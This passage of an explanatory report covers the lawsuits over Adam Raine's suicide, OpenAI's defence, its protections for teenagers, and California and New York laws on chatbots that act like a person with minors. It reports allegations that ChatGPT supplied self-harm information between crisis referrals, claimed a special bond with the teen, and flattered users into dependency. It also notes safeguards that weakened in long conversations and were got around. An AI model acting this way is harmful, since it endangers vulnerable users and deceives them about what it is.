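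There is also a reasonable case for continuing the conversation, since a flat refusal may leave a distressed person with nobody to talk to. But a model can keep offering support while refusing to give information about suicide methods, and without presenting itself as a friend. In September 2025 a group of clinicians recommended that ChatGPT respond to suicidal users by saying that it isn't human and cannot give the support they need, and by asking them to contact someone they trust or a crisis line.

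The Raines also link the February change to a rise in Adam's use, from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 in April. But flagged messages were already increasing in December, and a written rule affects a model only through training or instructions. To connect the rule to Adam's death, the Raines need evidence of when and how OpenAI changed the model he was using.

The Raines' evidence about testing is more direct. GPT-4o scored 100% when OpenAI tested it on self-harm instructions with single prompts. In conversations of several turns, its score fell to 73.5%, according to OpenAI's August 2025 report on GPT-5. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long exchanges, a weakness that Common Sense Media's testers later found in several chatbots. The plaintiffs still have to show that OpenAI knew about this weakness before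 April 2025.

### OpenAI's defence

OpenAI responded in court on 25 November 2025, calling the death a tragedy but arguing that a full reading of the chats shows ChatGPT did not cause it. According to Claims Journal (2025), the company's lawyers wrote that Adam had told ChatGPT he'd had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he first used it. They wrote that in his last weeks he also told it that people he trusted had ignored his repeated requests for help, and that ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times.

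OpenAI also blamed misuse. Its terms of use require minors to have a parent's consent and forbid anyone to use ChatGPT for self-harm or to get around its safeguards. The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide* reports that OpenAI's filing accused Adam of breaking the terms and repeatedly disguising his intentions to bypass the warnings. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) adds that the Raines had quoted selected parts of the chats that needed more context. The company gave the court the transcripts under seal. In December it reported that the family had chosen to keep only some of them sealed.

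Edelson called the filing "disturbing" and said that OpenAI "tries to find fault in everyone else". He objected in particular to the argument that Adam had violated the terms, saying that Adam had used ChatGPT in the way OpenAI had programmed it to act.

The family has the better argument on the terms of use. California's design-defect test covers any use a company could reasonably foresee, and OpenAI could easily foresee that an unhappy 16-year-old would ignore the terms. The claim that Adam disguised his intentions could matter more, because a model can't respond to a danger it can't recognise. But the Raines quote ChatGPT telling him in his last conversation with it, "I know what you're asking", which is hard to reconcile with a successful disguise.

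ChatGPT could have made the referrals and also written the harmful replies. In the original complaint, the Raines themselves allege that it sometimes added crisis resources and then kept supplying information. A hundred referrals show that the safeguards often worked, but they don't excuse what the model may have written in between.

OpenAI's most persuasive point is about causation. The Raines' own filing quotes Adam telling ChatGPT that he had been suicidal since he was about 11, which makes it much harder to know what would have happened without ChatGPT. This doesn't defeat their case, because they argue that the design was a substantial factor in his death, not the only cause.

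### One case among many

By early 2026, several families and users were suing OpenAI in different California counties. Seven other sets of plaintiffs asked for the cases to be coordinated, which puts similar lawsuits before one judge. Judge Stephen Murphy of the Superior Court of California agreed on 3 February in *Order re: Petition for Coordination* (2026), and grouped twelve cases under the title *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (JCCP 5431). OpenAI supported coordination, but the Raines opposed it.

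Coordination had a possible downside for the Raines, whose suit was the earliest of the twelve by case number. Murphy's order paused all the suits until a judge was in place to handle them together, and nobody could file further challenges to the complaints during the pause. However, coordination saves the parties from arguing the same points in several courts and reduces the risk of conflicting rulings.

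Judge Ethan Schulman now oversees the proceeding. It had grown to 33 lawsuits by 1 December 2026, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The Raines had demanded a jury trial, but there was no verdict yet, and the parties still disputed whether product liability law applies to ChatGPT.

National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reports that OpenAI calls ChatGPT "a software-based service". Judge Conway partly rejected a similar argument in Garcia's case. AI companies may also invoke Section 230, the federal law that protects online platforms from liability for content that users supply. That defence looks weaker for a chatbot than for a social network, because the company's own model generates the replies.

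Plaintiffs face another difficulty, according to National Law Review, because no engineer programs a language model's individual replies. A court looking for a safer design may struggle to identify the decision that produced a harmful sentence. The October amendment gives the Raines a partial answer, because people at OpenAI wrote the Model Spec and chose when to change it.

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia also sued OpenAI, each in their own state's courts. The eight suits share lawyers and long identical passages, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). Florida had filed a similar suit in June.

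The attorneys general mainly accuse OpenAI of falsely advertising its products as safe, particularly to parents. They cite sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company manipulated users into dependency, and they accuse it of collecting children's data without proper consent. They also challenge the 12+ and 13+ age ratings OpenAI claimed for its app. A state that sues over misleading claims may not have to prove that a chatbot caused a particular death, which is the hardest part of the Raines' case. The states' suits also cover tax advice, medical advice and misbehaving AI agents, so personlike design is only a small part of them.

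### ChatGPT's protections for teenagers

After its August 2025 post about long conversations, OpenAI introduced parental controls in September. A parent and a teenager link their accounts when one accepts the other's invitation. The parent can then block use at certain hours and turn off memory, voice mode or image generation. A linked teenage account also gets stricter limits on graphic material and on sexual, romantic or violent role-play. Parents can't read the conversations. A teenager can unlink the accounts, but OpenAI notifies the parent.

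The controls also include alerts. When OpenAI's systems detect possible self-harm, a small team of trained reviewers checks the case, and the company contacts the parent if the team sees signs of acute distress. In their amended complaint, the Raines said that the controls do not alert parents when a child discusses suicide. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) states that parents do receive safety notifications. The disagreement may partly concern the threshold, since the Raines want a report whenever a minor expresses suicidal thoughts, while OpenAI sends alerts only in cases its reviewers consider acute.

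In December 2025 OpenAI added principles for users under 18 to the Model Spec. Under these principles, the model should encourage offline relationships, remind teenagers that it is not human, and avoid romantic role-play and first-person expressions of intimacy, even in fiction. In January 2026 OpenAI introduced age prediction, which uses signals such as how long an account has existed and when it is usually active. The teenage settings apply when the user's age is uncertain. Adults misclassified as teenagers can prove their age through Persona, which Character.AI also uses.

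OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. The Raines had complained that the model was still available to minors. Later that month OpenAI described new tests that simulate long conversations about mental health, which address the weakness of its single-prompt testing. It also announced a feature that lets adults name a trusted contact for the company to notify.

These measures restrict different things:

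| Measure | What it limits |
|---|---|
| Blocked hours | Time |
| Stricter content settings | Content, including romantic role-play |
| Turning off memory | A personlike feature, but only if a parent chooses to |
| Alerts to parents | Neither content nor time; an adult may learn of a crisis |
| Age prediction | Nothing by itself; it selects which accounts get teenage settings |
| Under-18 principles | Content and some personlike behaviour |

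Only the under-18 principles limit personlike behaviour without relying on a parent. They would rule out a chatbot girlfriend, and a model that follows them should not compare itself favourably with a teenager's brother. ChatGPT can still write in a warm first-person voice and remember what a teenager confides. The principles show how OpenAI intends ChatGPT to behave, but a model may break a written rule, as the Raines' allegations about GPT-4o suggest.

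Early independent tests found problems with the protections. The Raines cite a *Washington Post* reporter who got around the parental controls within minutes. Common Sense Media's testers found that ChatGPT still had lapses in long conversations with the teenage protections switched on. Both tests preceded the under-18 principles and age prediction, so they don't measure the current system.

One newer lawsuit concerns events after those changes. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died by suicide in April 2026. According to Focal News, his father alleges that ChatGPT acted as a philosophy mentor and romanticised death, and that it neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services when Mathias expressed suicidal thoughts. The allegations are untested and don't establish whether OpenAI's systems had identified him as a minor. If they are accurate, the protections failed in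 a case much like the one that prompted them.

The Raines object that parental controls put the burden on families. A parent has to know the controls exist and persuade the teenager to accept them, and a teenager in crisis who wants privacy has reason to refuse. The Raines say they learned what their son had been telling ChatGPT only after he died. Age prediction reduces this burden because it doesn't depend on a parent, but like Character.AI's system, it can mistake a minor for an adult. That mistake could become more serious as OpenAI loosens its rules for adults. In October 2025, Altman promised a version of ChatGPT that would "act like a friend" if users wanted it to.

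Privacy is the other main objection. An alert requires strangers to read part of a teenager's conversation, and some teenagers may stop confiding in anyone if they expect their parents to be alerted. An alert could also make things worse for a child whose parents are the source of the distress. The concern about human review extends to adults. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* describes a proposed class action, filed by two users in September 2026, alleging that OpenAI let outside companies review millions of chats without consent. Age prediction also reduces privacy for adults who must show their face or an identity document to recover their normal settings. Altman has acknowledged this compromise and defended it as worthwhile for the safety of minors. The same tradeoff is easy to defend for alerts about an immediate danger to life, but harder as the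 threshold falls and reviewers read more conversations that pose no danger.

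## State laws on chatbots that act like a person with minors

OpenAI and Character.AI adopted their protections for teenagers voluntarily, and either could weaken them. California and New York have since made some of these protections mandatory. California's SB 243, from October 2025, mainly requires companies to tell children that they are talking to a machine. A year later, New York barred chatbots from claiming to have feelings or opinions when talking to children.

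| Bill | Outcome | Who can enforce it | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 243 (California) | Signed 13 October 2025 | Injured users, by suing | From 1 January 2026; annual reports from 1 July 2027 |
| AB 1064 (California) | Vetoed 13 October 2025 | Would have let individuals sue | Never took effect |
| SB 1119, "Adam's Law" (California) | Signed 10 September 2026 | Public prosecutors; harmed children and their parents | Mostly from 1 July 2027; first audits due by 1 January 2029 |
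| S 9051 (New York) | Signed 28 October 2026 | State attorney general | From 1 January 2027 |

### SB 243 and disclosure

California's SB 243, *Companion chatbots* (2025), defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. The definition excludes customer-service bots and most simple voice assistants. It depends on what a system can do, not on how a company markets it, so many general-purpose chatbots qualify, as the law firm ZwillGen pointed out.

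Companies must disclose that a chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might take it for a human. They must also publish a protocol for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm, and refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. When a company knows that a user is a minor, it must tell them they are talking to AI, then remind them and suggest a break at least every three hours. It must also take reasonable measures to prevent sexually explicit images and to stop the chatbot from telling a minor to engage in sexual conduct. Injured users can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

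SB 243 does not stop a chatbot from telling a child that it loves them. A teenager who chats for two and a half hours every evening would never see the law's reminder. Common Sense Media's testers soon stopped noticing the permanent notice on Character.AI, which is a reason to doubt that an occasional reminder would do much more.

### AB 1064 and the veto

Common Sense Media sponsored a stricter bill by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan. AB 1064 would have barred companies from offering a companion chatbot to anyone under 18 unless it was "not foreseeably capable" of certain harmful behaviour. The California Legislature's *Governor's Veto* (2025) lists what the bill targeted, including encouragement of self-harm, violence or disordered eating, unsupervised therapy, and sexually explicit conversation. The bill also targeted excessive sycophancy, which meant putting validation of the child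 ahead of accuracy or safety.

The list did not include simulated friendship. As written in April 2025, the bill would have banned emotionally manipulative chatbots, according to The Markup, but later amendments narrowed it.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed AB 1064 hours after signing SB 243, Newsday reported. He wrote that he supported the bill's aim but that its restrictions were so broad they might "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of chatbots. He wanted teenagers to learn to use AI safely and promised to work on another bill the following year.

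A coalition led by the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, had made a similar argument. It gave the example of a chatbot that answers a question about healthy eating. The answer would help most teenagers but might reinforce one teenager's eating disorder, and the company would be liable even though the chatbot had no information about it.

Supporters replied that the bill covered only the most egregious behaviour. That was largely true of the behaviours it listed, but its legal standard was much stricter. A language model can answer the same question in many ways, so no developer can show that it will never give a harmful answer. Read literally, "not foreseeably capable" could have barred minors from every general-purpose chatbot, however rarely it gave such answers. Newsom's objection was therefore reasonable, although the legislature could have met it by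 changing the standard and keeping the list.

### From the veto to Adam's Law

Common Sense Media's *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids’ AI Safety Legislation* (2025) blamed the veto on a multimillion-dollar industry campaign. A day later, OpenAI announced that it would allow erotica for verified adults. In her office's *OpenAI Announces “Erotica” for ChatGPT Days After Lobbying Against Child Safety Legislation* (2025), Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan accused the company of putting usage ahead of safety.

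Within months of the California governor's veto of its bill, Common Sense Media was working with OpenAI, whose ChatGPT it had recently rated "high risk" for minors. Early in 2026 they proposed a ballot measure, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act, which would have asked California's voters to approve a set of chatbot rules. The alliance offered Common Sense Media a way around the governor. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Companion chatbots* (2026), other child safety advocates and civil society groups criticised both the measure and the decision to bypass the legislature. The partners halted the effort, but SB 1119 and a parallel Assembly bill built on its framework, so OpenAI helped to shape the rules that now apply to it.

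The bereaved parents gave lawmakers a more personal reason to act. Megan Garcia spoke for SB 243 at the state Capitol in April 2025. Matthew and Maria Raine endorsed SB 1119, which is named after their son Adam, as "a serious and much needed step forward". Lawmakers sometimes treated the families' allegations as established fact. *A Victory for Children*, a press release from the office of Senator Steve Padilla, one of the bill's authors, says Adam died "after coaching by ChatGPT", which no court has found. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* reports that Assemblymember Alex Bores also cited Adam's death when the New York Assembly unanimously passed S 9051.

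OpenAI endorsed SB 1119 in a letter to Governor Newsom three days before the bill passed (OpenAI, *Senate Bill 1119 (Padilla, Wicks, Bauer-Kahan)*, 2026). Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Tried to Lobby Gavin Newsom Before Kids’ AI Chatbot Safety* cites a Politico report that OpenAI's chief executive had also sought to speak with the governor to influence the legislation. O’Leary wrote in *OpenAI supports California’s bill to advance youth AI safety* (2026) that the company's own rules for teenagers already prohibit romantic engagement, encouragement of emotional dependence, and claims to be human or sentient. The law would therefore require fairly few changes to what OpenAI says it does, while holding competitors to similar rules. OpenAI's list of the provisions it supports includes independent audits but not families' right to sue.

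### What Adam's Law requires

SB 1119 uses SB 243's definition of a companion chatbot, so it probably applies to ChatGPT as well as Character.AI. Companies must either find out users' ages or give everyone children's protections. For most users, the age will come from the phone's operating system or app store. *California Tech Legislation Roundup* (Williams and Tobin-Miyaji, 2025) explains that a separate California law makes users enter their age when they set up a device, without requiring identity documents. Apps then receive an age range. This works if a parent sets up the phone, but a teenager who does it alone can lie. Common Sense Media had called for something stronger than asking for a birth date.

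According to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), minors' accounts must by default limit chats to one hour per session and two hours a day. Push notifications and memory between conversations are also off by default, though companies can turn memory on for 16- and 17-year-olds if they add effective safeguards. OpenAI had argued that memory supports learning and helps ChatGPT recognise worrying patterns. Only a parent with a linked account can change the defaults. The time limit covers homework as well as companionship, so a 17-year-old whose parents never link an account could lose access halfway through an essay.

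Under the enacted text, a company that identifies a credible threat of imminent self-harm can either notify a linked parent or give the child a direct connection to a crisis helpline. It must try to notify a parent only once it knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed. This is weaker than the rule described in Padilla's press release, which says the law requires notice to a parent when there is a credible threat. The June version would have required notice to linked parents within 12 hours of any substantial risk of serious harm. That was closer to what the Raines are seeking in court.

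On personlike behaviour, the bill became stricter. The Assembly committee's summary of the June version mentions claims to be sentient, conscious or human. The enacted law also requires reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from:

- claiming to be "capable of emotion";
- expressing or simulating romantic interest in a child;
- claiming to understand a child because of a special relationship with them;
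- encouraging a child to rely on it for emotional support;
- flattering a child out of proportion to the context.

The provision on special relationships closely matches the Raines' allegation that ChatGPT told Adam it had seen everything about him while his brother had not. But the law still lets a chatbot say "I" and give opinions, and doesn't expressly stop it from calling itself a friend. A single prohibited reply isn't necessarily a violation if the company had taken reasonable measures to prevent it.

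Companies must assess the risks to children before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot. Independent auditors must then check compliance every two years. The full audits stay confidential, but companies must publish summaries. Firms with less than $500 million in annual revenue need no audit until 2032, which may exempt many dedicated companion apps.

Prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. Children who suffer actual harm can also sue, as can parents on their behalf. These families would have an advantage over Garcia and the Raines because they could rely on a duty written in the statute instead of persuading a court that the chatbot was a defective product. They would still have to prove that the violation caused the harm.

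The law may also leave companies with fewer duties towards minors in the first half of 2027 than they had in 2026. It deletes SB 243's special rules for known minors, including the three-hour reminder, and sets no date for the deletion, which would therefore normally take effect on 1 January 2027. The replacement rules start on 1 July 2027.

### New York's limits on personlike chatbots

New York went further in restricting simulated friendship. State Senator Kristen Gonzalez developed S 9051 with Common Sense Media and the state attorney general, Letitia James, according to the New York State Senate. Common Sense Media's fact sheet, *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), lists features that simulate companionship among the bill's targets. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill, she said that no company should offer children chatbots "pretending to be their friend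 or more" (Yanes, 2026, *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human*).

The June text, the New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026), applies to almost any chatbot that holds a continuing conversation. Customer-service, research and technical tools are exempt only if they can't discuss anything else. The text lists twelve prohibited features. With a minor, a chatbot may not:

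- suggest that it is human, alive or experiencing human emotions, even as a fictional character;
- state or imply that it has a personal or professional relationship with the user;
- present its replies as personal opinions, or make emotional appeals;
- flatter the user;
- ask unsolicited questions about the user's emotions;
- use personal information from an earlier session or from more than 12 hours before.

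The other features include sexual material and encouragement of self-harm or secrecy. The attorney general can add further features that simulate companionship and can seek up to $25,000 per violation. Unlike SB 1119, the text doesn't give families a new right to sue.

The 12-hour rule would make it much harder for a chatbot to resemble a friend who remembers yesterday's conversation. It might also prevent the chatbot from considering that a teenager mentioned self-harm the day before. Common Sense Media's testers criticised chatbots for missing symptoms spread over several messages, so the rule could work against another of the group's aims.

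### One question under three laws

Suppose a 15-year-old asks a chatbot, "Do you care about me?" A warm, personlike reply might be "Of course I care about you. I'd miss you if you stopped talking to me." A warm reply that makes clear the chatbot is an AI might be "I'm an AI, so I can't care about you the way a person does. But your question matters, and I'm glad you asked it. Are you feeling lonely today?"

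| Law | Personlike reply | Reply that says it is an AI |
|---|---|---|
| SB 243 | Allowed, if the company makes the required disclosures | Allowed |
| SB 1119 | The company must take reasonable measures to prevent it | Allowed |
| S 9051 | Prohibited | Probably allowed, but some of the wording is risky |

Under SB 1119, the personlike reply is a problem because it claims emotions, such as caring about someone and missing them. A company that had trained and tested its model to avoid such claims might still have complied. S 9051 makes no similar allowance for reasonable measures, and the reply also implies a personal relationship.

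The second reply is much safer, but "I'm glad" describes an emotion, and "your question matters" could count as an opinion. The attorney general might also consider the question about loneliness unsolicited. A cautious company could delete all three, leaving only "I'm an AI, so I can't care about you the way a person does." That reply is accurate, but a lonely 15-year-old might find it cold.

### Objections and replies

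Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, a data protection nonprofit, said in ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026) that the law's broad terms leave it unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". CCIA's Sepe (2026), in *CCIA Comments on NY S 9051 A 10379*, argued that vague definitions would discourage companies from offering useful AI to young people. The Business Council's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* warned of an effective ban on minors using general-purpose tools, the same concern that led Newsom to veto AB 1064.

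The attorney general can clarify the terms through regulations. Some, such as claiming to be human, are already clear enough. The rule on opinions is much harder to apply, because a student who asks which of two opening paragraphs is better needs something very like an opinion. With penalties of up to $25,000 per violation, some companies may decide that serving minors isn't worth the risk.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank, worries about what children would lose if chatbots were restricted. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) opposes bans, time limits and content restrictions, and favours parental controls, more research and targeted rules for conversations about suicide. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Companion chatbots* (2026) acknowledges that, at their best, companion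 chatbots can improve users' social skills, support their learning or ease their loneliness.

Neither SB 1119 nor S 9051 bans chatbots for minors, and a chatbot can explain algebra without claiming to have feelings. But New York's rule against portraying a human character seems to prohibit a chatbot from playing a friend so that a teenager can rehearse an apology. Some teenagers in Common Sense Media's survey said practising social skills this way had helped them in real life.

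Ambrose also considers age verification ineffective and objects that checking everyone inconveniences adults and makes companies collect more personal data. ITIF would prefer an optional setting that lets a parent mark a device as a child's. California's system is fairly close to this, except that every user must enter an age. New York accepts a stated age only from users who say they are minors. This makes its system harder for teenagers to evade than California's, but adults who refuse an age check would get the restricted chatbot. To limit the loss of privacy, New York requires companies to offer at least one method that avoids government identification or keeps the user anonymous, and they must generally delete the data immediately.

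The Electronic Frontier Foundation opposed an early version of SB 243, saying it "would not survive First Amendment scrutiny". The newer laws are more vulnerable to this objection because they restrict what a chatbot says as well as requiring disclosures. Judge Conway's preliminary order in Garcia's case left open whether a chatbot's output is speech. If it is, states could more easily defend a rule against pretending to be human, which protects against deception, than a rule against expressing opinions. Darja Djordjevic, a Stanford doctor who worked on Common Sense Media's tests, argued that society should weigh free speech against the need to protect adolescents' development. Courts have not always accepted such arguments. In early 2025 a federal judge blocked part of a California law, backed by Common Sense Media, that restricted phone notifications to children.

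Gluck said other states could copy California's or New York's approach in 2027, while Ambrose warned that differing state rules would make compliance harder. Congress had not barred AI companions for minors when Hochul signed S 9051. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that a Senate committee advanced four proposals on addictive design and AI chatbots in August 2026, setting up a conflict with the House, which had already passed its own package.
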